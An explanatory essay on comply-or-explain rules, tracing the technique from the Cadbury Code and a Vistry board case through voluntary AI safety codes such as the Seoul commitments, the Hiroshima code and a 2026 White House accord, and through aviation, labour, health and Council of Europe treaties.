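# Comply-or-explain rules in international AI governance and whether they constrain developers

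## What comply or explain means and how it is supposed to work

Comply or explain is a regulatory technique that requires an organisation either to follow a written code of conduct or to explain, publicly or to an authority, why it has departed from it. Only an unexplained departure breaks the rule. The technique began in 1992 in British corporate governance, which covers how boards direct companies and answer to shareholders. Banking supervisors and treaty drafters later adopted it, and partial versions now appear in codes for developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

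### One person in two posts

In January 2024 the board of Vistry, one of Britain's largest housebuilders, announced that it had asked its chief executive, Greg Fitzgerald, to serve as chair too. The chair leads the board and the board oversees the chief executive, so anyone who holds both posts is partly their own supervisor. The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains for companies listed in the UK, advises in Provision 9 that one person should not hold both posts and that a chief executive should not become chair of the same company. A board that wants to make an exception should consult major shareholders beforehand, give all shareholders its reasons when it makes the appointment, and publish those reasons on the company's website.

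The trade magazine Building reported that the move followed a year of shareholder revolts over executive pay, which had led three non-executive directors (board members with no management job) to leave. At the annual meeting in May 2024, 79.28% of votes favoured Fitzgerald's re-election and just over a fifth opposed it. This triggered Provision 4 of the Code, under which a company should consult its shareholders and publish an update within six months if 20% or more of votes go against the board.

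Vistry published the update in November as *Update on Annual General Meeting re-election of Gregory Paul Fitzgerald vote* (2024). In it the board acknowledged that the combined role departed from the Code and was the main worry of some shareholders. As a safeguard, the board pointed to a new senior independent director, Rob Woodward, who would add oversight and give investors someone other than the chair to talk to. It had also arranged an outside evaluation of the board that covered the combined role. The statement is fairly specific about the safeguard but gives no reason for combining the posts, although Provision 9 called for the board to give shareholders its reasons at the time of the appointment.

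The arrangement lasted about two years. According to Vistry's *Executive Chair and CEO to retire* (2026), Fitzgerald would step down as chair at the annual meeting of May 2026 and stay on as chief executive for up to twelve months while the board looked for a successor. Vistry named Woodward as the next chair and cited the Code's recommendations. Because the company moved to what the Code recommends when Fitzgerald was retiring, it is unclear whether the rule worked slowly or did not matter much.

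### A voluntary code under a binding rule

Nobody could use Provision 9 to forbid the appointment, because the Code itself is not binding. The binding requirement is in the listing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, which a company accepts when it lists its shares. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), a UK company's annual report must state whether the company complied with all relevant provisions of the Code throughout the year. If it did not, the report must name the provisions it did not comply with, give the period of non-compliance for any continuing provision, and explain the company's reasons. A separate FCA rule requires an issuer that decides not to refer to any code provisions to explain that decision.

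So Vistry could combine the posts as long as it disclosed that it had done so. Leaving out the statement would have broken a binding rule, but the listing rule sets no standard for the reasons given. A company that gives a weak reason has therefore, on the face of the text, done what the FCA requires. The FRC tells investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory and to hold directors to account if it is weak.

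Another rule in the same FCA chapter requires a company that has stopped meeting one particular listing requirement (UKLR 6.2.3R) to say so in its annual report and give the background and reasons. This disclosure is much like an explanation under comply or explain, but the FCA can still take action over the breach itself. Under comply or explain, a company that does not comply has met its obligation to the regulator once it explains why.

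Companies use the freedom to depart from the code's provisions. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 sampled companies departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and annual reviews of the board. The explanations varied in quality. The increase may reflect more departures or more candour about them, so it is not necessarily a bad sign.

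### Why the Cadbury Committee chose this design

The two layers go back to a committee under Adrian Cadbury, which the FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up in May 1991. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, they did so because confidence in listed companies had fallen after the sudden collapses of the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck, whose published accounts had looked healthy. The committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a short Code of Best Practice. This is widely seen as the first comply-or-explain governance code, according to ICAEW's *Cadbury report*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute. The 1992 report already held that the chair and chief executive should in principle be separate, because combining the roles concentrated considerable power.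 The Stock Exchange intended to make the statement of compliance a condition of listing and to enforce it like any other listing condition, with public censure among the sanctions.

The committee considered a statutory code but argued that a voluntary one with compulsory disclosure would work better. It thought a statute would set a minimum, and boards would be more likely to meet its letter than its spirit. A voluntary code could aim for best practice and leave shareholders to press for its adoption. The committee also expected that smaller companies might struggle with parts of the Code for a time, and it allowed them to give reasons instead of complying. The FRC's current list of acceptable grounds for departing is similar: size, complexity, history and ownership structure. Because the committee expected best practice to change, it recommended that its sponsors appoint a successor by June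 1995 to check how far companies were complying and whether the Code needed updating.

The committee openly warned that legislation and outside regulation would probably follow if companies did not back its recommendations. The original comply-or-explain rule was therefore never purely an appeal to shareholders. Boards also had a reason to make it succeed, because they would like the alternative less.

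These reasons appeal to people who write rules for AI partly because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, differ in ways that matter for safety. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can monitor how customers use it and can withdraw it. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, can do neither once others have copied them. A provision on monitoring misuse might therefore suit the first but make little sense for the second. Good practice also changes faster in AI than in corporate governance, as new models outgrow the tests that developers designed for older ones. Developers set out much of this practice in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

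Governments agree more easily on soft law, meaning texts that state expected conduct without being legally binding, than on a treaty with penalties. Comply or explain seems to give soft law some influence over conduct without forcing anyone to settle whether it should be binding.

However, two conditions the Cadbury Committee could rely on are much less secure for AI. The Committee said its Code closely reflected existing best practice, so boards had working examples of compliance to copy. It also relied on shareholders to judge companies' explanations, and shareholders owned the companies and stood to lose money from bad governance. The people a dangerous AI model would harm are mostly not the developer's shareholders, and they have no vote on its board.

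### What the device is not

People also use the term "comply or explain" for several similar arrangements. These apply pressure at different points, so it matters which one an AI instrument contains.

A voluntary pledge has a code but no binding rule behind it, so a company that departs from what it promised does not have to issue a statement. The Cadbury Code would have been at most a pledge if the Stock Exchange had not backed it with a listing obligation.

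A plain disclosure duty requires an organisation to publish information, but no code sets an expected answer. The FCA's listing rules contain both a disclosure duty and a comply-or-explain rule. Under the disclosure duty, a company must publish figures on the sex or gender identity and the ethnic background of its board and senior managers. Under the comply-or-explain rule, it must also state whether it has met certain targets, including a board with at least 40% women, and give its reasons if it has not. Without the targets, a company with an all-male board would have to report that figure but not explain it.

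"Apply and explain" removes the option to depart. The UK Code contains broad Principles and specific Provisions, and the FCA treats them differently. A company must describe how it has applied the Principles, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate what it did, and cannot simply report that it has not applied them. Under comply or explain, by contrast, the reader first learns whether the company complied at all.

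Comply or explain differs from a waiver in when the justification is due. An applicant for a waiver must persuade an authority to release it from an otherwise binding rule before it acts, and the authority may refuse. Vistry's board needed nobody's permission under the Code, so it decided, acted and accounted for itself afterwards. This order is largely why comply or explain is cheap to run and easy to abuse.

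Comply or explain is hardest to distinguish from a binding law that accepts alternative means of compliance. Such a law fixes the outcome and lets an organisation reach it by following a recognised code or by another method it can defend, as the EU does for general-purpose AI models. An organisation that doesn't follow the code must still explain itself, so the paperwork may look the same, but the explanation has to show that it meets the law another way. It can't just say that it judged a measure unnecessary, which can be a complete answer under comply or explain.

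### The argument in five premises

Why should having to give reasons change what anyone does? The argument needs five premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The code states definite conduct, so that a reader can tell following it from departing from it.
2. Organisations declare their departures truthfully.
3. Their explanations carry enough information for someone to judge them.
4. A competent reviewer (an investor, a customer, a public authority) does judge them.
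5. The reviewer can make a poor explanation cost more than compliance.

Provision 9 is about as definite as a code gets, since one person either holds both posts or does not. Principle F of the same Code is less definite. It says chairs should demonstrate objective judgement throughout their tenure, and it is hard to imagine a board announcing a departure from that. Much of what one would want from AI developers, such as "adequate" testing or "appropriate" safeguards, is closer to Principle F, and a company can claim to meet such requirements whatever it does.

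Some declarations are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone could see who chaired Vistry, but outsiders can see much less of how a company controls its risks. The listing rules require auditors to review the parts of the statement that deal with Provision 6, on how staff can raise concerns, and Provisions 24 to 29, on audit, risk and internal control. For the rest, readers rely on the board's word. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) mentions several companies that reported full compliance but had departed from a provision without disclosing it.

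A boilerplate explanation, one that would fit any organisation, defeats the purpose of comply or explain even when it is true. If a board justifies an exception by writing that its chair continues to lead effectively, investors learn only that the board approves of the chair. They need to know why the exception suits this company in particular, what risk it carries and how long it will last.

The fourth premise is easier to meet in corporate governance than it would be for AI. A fund manager can form a sensible view on whether one person should be both chair and chief executive from the annual report and a phone call. To judge whether a developer was right to skip a safety test, a reviewer needs technical knowledge and quite possibly access to the model. The Vistry vote also shows that the consequences of shareholder dissent can be limited. Opposition from a fifth of the votes obliged the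 board to consult and report back, but Fitzgerald kept both posts.

Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. For example, if a reviewer can impose heavy penalties but cannot tell good explanations from bad, it will penalize companies for both kinds or for neither, and either way a company gains nothing by having good reasons.

### Three options and what they cost

A simple cost comparison makes the last premise more exact. Suppose a code for AI developers says that outside experts should test each new model before release, and a developer would rather not wait for them. The developer has three options, each with an expected cost. This is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, plus anything the developer is certain to pay.

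- It can comply, at cost c. This covers the testing itself and whatever the developer gives up by waiting, such as sales lost to a rival that releases sooner.
- It can depart and give a poor explanation, at cost e + p × s. Here e is the cost of producing the explanation, p is the chance that a reviewer acts on it, and s is the penalty if the reviewer does, whether in lost customers, lost votes or a supervisor's sanction.
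- It can depart and claim compliance falsely, at cost d × f, where d is the chance that someone detects the falsehood and f is the penalty that follows.

A developer that cares only about these costs picks the smallest. It complies when c is lower than both e + p × s and d × f, so the rule can only get it to follow provisions that cost less than the smaller of those two amounts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 10, e is 1, p is 0.1 and s is 50. A poor explanation then costs 1 + 5 = 6, so the developer has no reason to comply. If d is 0.05 and f is 100, a false claim costs 5, the lowest cost of any option. If reviewers become four times as harsh about poor explanations and s rises to 200, explaining badly costs 21, but the developer still lies because a false claim still costs 5. If detection also improves and d rises to 0.3, a false claim costs 30 and compliance, at 10, becomes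 the best choice. Better detection alone, with s still at 50, would have moved the developer from lying to writing boilerplate.

The five premises correspond fairly directly to the symbols. Truthful declaration depends on d and f. Informative explanations and competent reviewers together determine p. If the code is so vague that almost any conduct counts as following it, c drops towards zero and every developer "complies" without doing anything differently.

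The design also depends on p × s falling only on poor explanations. A developer with a good reason to depart should face only e, though e may be somewhat larger because a specific explanation takes more work than a stock one. The rule is meant to separate organisations that the provision suits, which follow it, from those it does not suit, which explain why. If reviewers treat every departure as suspect, the rule no longer separates the two groups. The FRC (2026) acknowledged in March that this had happened in Britain, where a culture of suspicion among companies, investors and their advisers leads companies to declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve shareholders better. In its new guidance, the FRC asks investors to treat a well-argued departure as a good sign.

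The model leaves out a good deal. It treats a company as one calculating person, but the executive who wants to depart from the code may not be the one who bears the consequences if it goes wrong. Some people follow a code because they think it is right, because their company always has, or because their lawyers advise it, and they never compare c with anything else. Some false claims are honest mistakes. Reputation builds up over years, so a penalty this year may depend on what reviewers remember from the year before.

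The three options also leave out silence. That is reasonable for a British listed company, because saying nothing breaks the listing rule and the FCA can act on it. Most international soft law has no such binding rule, so a developer has the fourth option of saying nothing, and may face almost no consequences for it.

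## What the voluntary international AI codes ask developers to explain

Under every major voluntary code for advanced AI, a developer can depart from the text without saying so. A comply-or-explain code states definite conduct and requires those who depart from it to declare the departure and give reasons. The Cadbury Code, with the listing rule behind it, met all three conditions. Two of the AI texts contain some definite conduct, but none obliges a developer to declare a departure publicly or to justify one.

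| Text | Definite conduct? | Must a developer declare a departure? | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | One item: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | No | No |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | Very little | No | No |
| OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code (February 2025) | None of its own; 39 questions about practice | Only if it chooses to report, by answering "no" | No |
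| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Some: an auditor and an internal team by fixed dates | Not publicly | No |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No | No | No |

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul, and four more joined later. The twenty include most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral and several Chinese and Korean companies. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. To show how they were doing this, each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

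That deadline is the only definite item, since anyone can check whether a document exists. The promise to stop is less strict than it looks, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. A reader could tell that a company had broken that promise only if it published its thresholds and test results in enough detail to compare them.

A duty to explain would fit most naturally in the seventh commitment, on transparency. Companies agreed to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, but they may withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk", which would cover details of how a model could help someone make a weapon. They may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

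Both exceptions are reasonable, but each company decides when they apply and does not have to disclose when it has used them. If a framework contains nothing on how the company protects its model weights from theft, a reader cannot tell whether the company has withheld its arrangements or has none. Under the commitments, companies should still share the fuller information with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". A government that received it could act as a reviewer, though the commitments do not assign it that role.

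The eighth commitment comes closer to a comply-or-explain rule. Companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help assess risks and check whether the company follows its framework. A company that involves no outsiders would have to say so, but wouldn't have to explain why.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The other nine did so afterwards, several in the last days before the Paris summit. The timing suggests that a specific promise with a deadline can lead companies to act even when nobody can demand an explanation, although some of the nine were probably also preparing for the EU's AI Act.

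METR's list showed no framework for eight signatories, including Mistral and China's Zhipu. Outsiders could easily notice a missing framework, but the commitments provide for no penalty or follow-up, and a company that missed the deadline did not have to acknowledge it. Some of the eight may have had a good reason. Inflection AI signed two months after most of its staff had left for Microsoft, when it was no longer competing to train the largest models. Under a comply-or-explain rule, it could have said so in two sentences, and readers could have distinguished it from a company that was still training frontier models but had not got as far as writing a framework.

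### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023. It contains eleven actions for developers of advanced AI systems, covering areas such as risk assessment, security, public reporting and the labelling of AI-generated content. The actions are broadly worded. The first calls for "appropriate measures" against risks throughout a system's life, and the seventh calls for watermarks and similar tools "where technically feasible". A company could do very little and still claim in good conscience to follow both.

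At first nobody collected information on whether companies followed the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 39 questions in seven sections. Organisations answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD asks participants to explain their methods, describe who is responsible for what and give concrete information about their policies, not just answer yes or no. But it sets no format or page limit, and each organisation decides whether to report on particular models or on the company as a whole.

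The OECD asks developers to describe the practices they have, whereas comply or explain requires British listed companies to explain why they lack a recommended practice. For example, the OECD asks whether the organisation uses independent outside experts to assess risks and, if so, how. A developer that uses none can answer "no" without giving a reason.

Several organisations marked questions as "not applicable", which can be a good explanation. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, skipped several sections because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. However, the OECD has not specified which organisations may skip which questions, so a developer could write "not applicable" for a question that clearly applies to it. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD specify which questions apply to each type of organisation, such as model developers and companies that build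 on other people's models. Readers could then treat a wrongly skipped question as a gap.

Participation has been modest. The OECD published the first 19 reports in early May 2025, and five more organisations had reported by late November. Of these 24 organisations, nine were Japanese, seven were American and eight were from six other countries. Three had fewer than ten employees, so the total is a poor guide to how much frontier AI development the reports cover. The OECD encourages participants to update their reports every year but cannot require it.

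None of the 24 came from France or China, so Mistral was missing here too, as were Zhipu, DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer. The Chinese companies could not submit reports, because the OECD accepts them only from organisations based in its member countries or in countries that have joined its AI recommendation or a related partnership. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework, fewer than half submitted a report.

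Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those who designed or used the framework. They found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave results such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting, which is a serious flaw in any statement of compliance. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can change after it has reported.

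Bogen and colleagues suggest that the best-resourced developers may give less complete answers than those with fewer resources. Some developers of large general-purpose models relied on already published policies and model documentation, and remained vague about how these worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. Companies under heavy public scrutiny have the staff to give fuller answers, but they also have more reason to be careful about what they disclose.

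The vague answers are partly due to the questionnaire. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a general yes is enough to answer. On privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail about them. This makes it hard to know how much of the vagueness was evasion.

The framework's designers mainly wanted companies to compare practices and learn from one another, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a failed comply-or-explain rule. Bogen and colleagues write that preparing a report can also help a company internally by revealing gaps and settling who is responsible for what. If so, reporting can change conduct even when nobody reviews the reports, although much of the evidence comes from companies that chose to take part and described their own experience.

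The same companies may not welcome a stricter version. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and, according to Bogen and colleagues, met objections to their proposal to score or rank the reports. Bogen and colleagues also expect that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose weaknesses relative to their peers. This is a fairly basic difficulty for anyone who hopes to turn the framework into a comply-or-explain rule, because such a rule works by exposing weaknesses.

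### Two pledges from late 2026

The White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is an agreement between one government and six companies. President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which later reports list under SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text under its other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

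- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

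In early December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

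These are more definite than most of the Seoul commitments or the G7's Hiroshima code. It is about as easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor as whether one person is both its chair and chief executive. An auditor could also make false declarations harder, because someone outside the company would see the facts.

It is less clear what the auditor will measure. The auditor is due a month before the standards, and because these are "internal" standards, each company will apparently be checked against its own rules. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a report by the American outlet Semafor that the controls are supposed to monitor certain "critical areas", which the parties have not fully defined.

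The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so the public may never see them. The press accounts of the accord also mention no duty to announce or explain a missed deadline. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism; the phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the December deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing them, if any, are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate.

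There is at least a reviewer, the White House's AI task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in October. The task force already meets the companies and could ask one that is late to explain why. Legislation is a possible next step, as with the Cadbury Code, because the accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. This threat is weak for now because Trump opposes federal AI legislation, though LaCasse expects the new Congress to take up AI safety again.

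The Dumfries House Principles aim to be international and are much vaguer. They came from a meeting in September 2026 between King Charles and AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December. The ten principles include that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. No developer would announce that it was departing from a principle as broad as honesty. The foundation would not see this as a defect, since *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the principles are meant to offer values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

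It is unclear whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but the foundation's own announcement names companies whose people helped develop the text. A company that only helped with the drafting has made no commitment from which it could depart. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the foundation developed the text in confidential talks. Outsiders therefore cannot see which firmer wording, if any, the companies turned down.

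An international text can contain definite promises, just as a single government's can. In Seoul, twenty companies from several continents promised to publish by a set date. But none of the recent summit or United Nations texts adds a duty to explain. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers volunteered to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which gives developers a code to follow.

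### Redrafting one Hiroshima action

To become a true comply-or-explain clause, the first action of the Hiroshima code would need a specific testing standard and a duty to explain any departure from it. Currently, developers should take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, including a mixture of internal and independent external testing. A developer can claim to have followed this after letting a consultant try out its model for an afternoon. If it tests only in-house, it can decide that external testing was not appropriate, without having to tell anyone.

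A redraft might read as follows, with time limits and scope invented for the example:

1. **Conduct.** Before a developer first offers a new frontier model to anyone outside the company, an independent evaluator spends at least four weeks testing whether the model can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. The developer gives the evaluator both the version it intends to release and a version without safeguards.
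2. **Declaration.** On the day of release, the developer publishes a statement, signed by a named director, of whether it followed paragraph 1 in full for this model.
3. **Reasons.** A developer that did not follow paragraph 1 in full identifies what it left out, gives its reasons for this particular model, describes what it did instead and what risk remains, and gives a date by which it will complete the missing work or explains why it does not intend to.
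4. **Confidential reasons.** If publishing a reason would help someone to cause serious harm, the developer gives that reason to a named public authority and states publicly that it has done so.

The first paragraph is the hardest to write. Its drafters have to replace "appropriate" with specifics about who tests, when, for how long, for which dangers and with what access. They also have to define their terms. Otherwise, a developer could call a new model an update, or hire an evaluator that gets most of its income from that developer. The details will also become outdated, and a review after about three years, as for the Cadbury Code, would be far too slow for a list of dangerous capabilities.

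The declaration covers one model at a time because a yearly company-wide report, which 13 of the 24 organisations gave the OECD, can hide a single rushed release. With a statement for each model, a reader can compare the evaluation date with the launch date. The signature gives one person a reason to ask whether the statement is true.

The third paragraph allows departures for cases like this one. Suppose a developer learns that attackers can use a flaw in its current model to steal customers' data. Its next model, almost ready, does not have the flaw, but four more weeks of testing would leave customers exposed. The developer releases the new model at once and explains why. It adds that outside experts tested the previous model in the spring, that the new one may have dangerous abilities they have not looked for, and that a full evaluation will finish within six weeks. This may well be the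 right decision, but a strict rule would have forbidden it. Under the existing Hiroshima wording, the developer could have made the same decision without telling anyone about the risk.

The fourth paragraph keeps the Seoul exception for dangerous information but requires a company to disclose when it relies on that exception. The redraft omits the commercial exception. Developers would probably object, and reasonably so when the reason for a departure is an unannounced product or a dispute with a supplier. But a company can usually say that it skipped a test, and roughly why, without revealing a trade secret.

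Some developers would refuse to sign such a clause. Following the existing action costs almost nothing. Following the redraft could cost a month's sales, and it would require giving outsiders a model without its safeguards, which is a security risk. Bogen and colleagues warn that demands for too much detail may discourage participation, especially by smaller companies. Limiting the clause to frontier developers would exempt most small companies, but it would not make the large ones, whose models matter most here, more willing to sign.

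Even a developer that signed could publish nothing, because paragraph 2 is itself only a promise to publish a statement. The G7 and the OECD cannot withhold anything like a stock exchange listing, but their member governments buy AI systems. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large corporate customers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts. Stricter purchasing rules would bar a government from buying a model until its developer had published the statement.

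## Treaties that require states to comply or explain

A treaty could supply the binding rule that the voluntary AI codes lack, but treaties normally bind states and leave companies to national law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) says that states bear most of the formal legal obligations in human rights law, including a duty to ensure that private actors under their control or influence respect human rights. Some treaties, such as the Rome Statute, do place obligations on individuals. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) argues that holding AI manufacturers to a convention would require enforcement, which would almost inevitably have to come through national legal systems.

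Under a comply-or-explain treaty, a government explains its own laws. A developer doesn't have to explain anything unless national law requires it to. A government could fully meet its treaty duty by admitting that it has no rules on testing AI models, and the developers on its territory would carry on as before.

### Aviation: notify the difference

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council adopts standards on matters such as pilot licensing, aircraft maintenance and air traffic control. Under Article 38, a state may depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. It must then notify ICAO immediately of how its practice differs from the standard. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its rules to match has sixty days to give notice. ICAO passes these notices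 on to the other states.

Article 38 does not require a state to give its reasons, so "comply or notify" would be a more accurate name. The lack of reasons matters less in aviation than it would elsewhere. If controllers in one country keep aircraft closer together than the standard allows, a foreign pilot needs to know that before arriving but has little use for the reason. The duty to notify applies only to ICAO's Standards, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* notes, but ICAO's assembly has urged states to report differences from its Recommended Practices as well.

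States have a poor record on even this modest duty. ICAO's safety and security audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO, according to its *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019), as excerpted by the engineering site GlobalSpec. Because the figure counts states, it doesn't show what share of differences went unreported. A state without a working system could have a handful of differences or several hundred, and it probably doesn't know how many it has.

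The second premise of the comply-or-explain argument, that organisations declare their departures truthfully, therefore holds only if organisations know when they have departed from a rule. British companies mostly meet this condition without effort, since a board knows whether its chair is also its chief executive. But to find out whether it complies, an aviation ministry has to compare its regulations and its inspectors' practice with thousands of international provisions that keep changing.

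Notifications alone could not have revealed the problem, because a state that has never checked its rules sends in the same blank return as a state that complies with everything. Auditors had to tell them apart. ICAO also made reporting harder than necessary. According to a paper for its 2013 assembly, a new electronic system was supposed to let states report differences once, for both the convention and the audit programme. Yet in its letters about amended standards, ICAO still told states to use an attached form. The extra paperwork probably explains some of the missing reports.

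Unlike most comply-or-explain schemes, aviation has a reviewer with real power. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A country whose rules fall short risks having its airlines turned away. This also gives the country a reason not to report a shortfall, since its own notice would give other states grounds for refusal. Audits reduce that temptation because they can reveal shortfalls that a country hasn't reported.

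### Labour: explain why you have not ratified

The International Labour Organization (ILO) asks for explanations earlier, before a government has ratified. Its members adopt conventions on subjects such as forced labour and workplace safety, and each government then decides whether to ratify. Under Article 19 of the ILO Constitution, a government must put a new convention before its legislature, or whichever authority can act on it, normally within a year and at most eighteen months. If that authority declines, the government need not ratify, but when the ILO's governing body asks, it must report on its law and practice on the subject and the difficulties that prevent or delay ratification.

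The ILO's reporting duty comes with membership of the organisation, so it applies even to states that have not joined a particular convention. Hardly any other treaty design does this. It is attractive for AI because a country that is home to several frontier developers could refuse to join a safety treaty and still have to explain its refusal. But the design depends on an organisation that nearly every state has already joined and wants to stay in, and there is no such organisation for AI.

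The reporting requirement is weakly enforced. ILO experts use the reports to survey law and practice in a given field, which is useful to anyone drafting labour law. If a government fails to put a convention before its legislature, Article 30 lets another member refer the matter to the governing body. It provides no such remedy if the government did so and then gave a weak reason for not ratifying. A government can write that its existing legislation is incompatible with the convention. This may be true, but it doesn't explain the decision not to ratify, since ratification would involve changing that legislation. The United States has ratified only two of the ILO's fundamental conventions, on the abolition of forced labour and the worst forms of child labour, despite being answerable for the others for decades.

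### Health: justify going further than the advice

The International Health Regulations come closest to a true comply-or-explain rule, although, unusually, they make states explain measures that are stricter than recommended. When a disease spreads across borders, the World Health Organization (WHO) may recommend how countries should treat travellers and goods. Article 43 lets a state take stricter measures if they are based on scientific principles and evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. If a measure significantly interferes with international traffic, for instance by refusing travellers entry or delaying them for more than 24 hours, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its public health rationale. WHO shares the rationale with other states and can ask the state to reconsider, but cannot overrule its decision. The state must also review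 the measure within three months.

The drafters asked for reasons from states that impose travel bans, because the bans hurt the country with the outbreak. A government that expects its neighbours to close their borders has a motive to hide the next outbreak.

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, WHO advised against general travel bans. Nearly a quarter of its member states imposed bans or other extra measures anyway, according to the independent panel under Barbara Stocking that assessed WHO's response in 2015. This figure does not show how many governments gave WHO a rationale, but a count from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic gives a better indication. On 7 February 2020, WHO used sources including press reports and public statements to count 72 states that had restricted travel. Only 23 of them (32%) had officially reported their measures to WHO. A state could report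 a measure without justifying it, so the share that gave an adequate rationale was presumably lower still.

Ministers who closed borders in those weeks faced frightened voters at home, and the worst they faced from WHO was a request to reconsider. By the comparison applied to developers, the penalty for explaining poorly, or not at all, was close to zero. The failure to explain is more regrettable because some of these governments may have been right. Early border controls arguably helped a few countries, especially islands, hold off the virus. If they had sent in their reasoning, other governments could have examined it in time to use it.

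### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention on the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. Canada, Japan, the United States and eight other non-European states took part in the negotiations, along with the EU.

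Its Article 3(1) requires each party (a state or the EU, once it has accepted the convention) to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, subparagraph (b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each party must file a declaration stating whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

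The article resembles comply or explain because it has a default, an alternative and a compulsory statement. But a party only has to declare how it will deal with companies and does not have to explain why it chose the alternative. Both routes also count as compliance, so the article is closer to a binding law that accepts alternative means, though a lenient one. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that a party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but that it need not pass new legislation and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures. A government could apparently point to company pledges like those made in Seoul.

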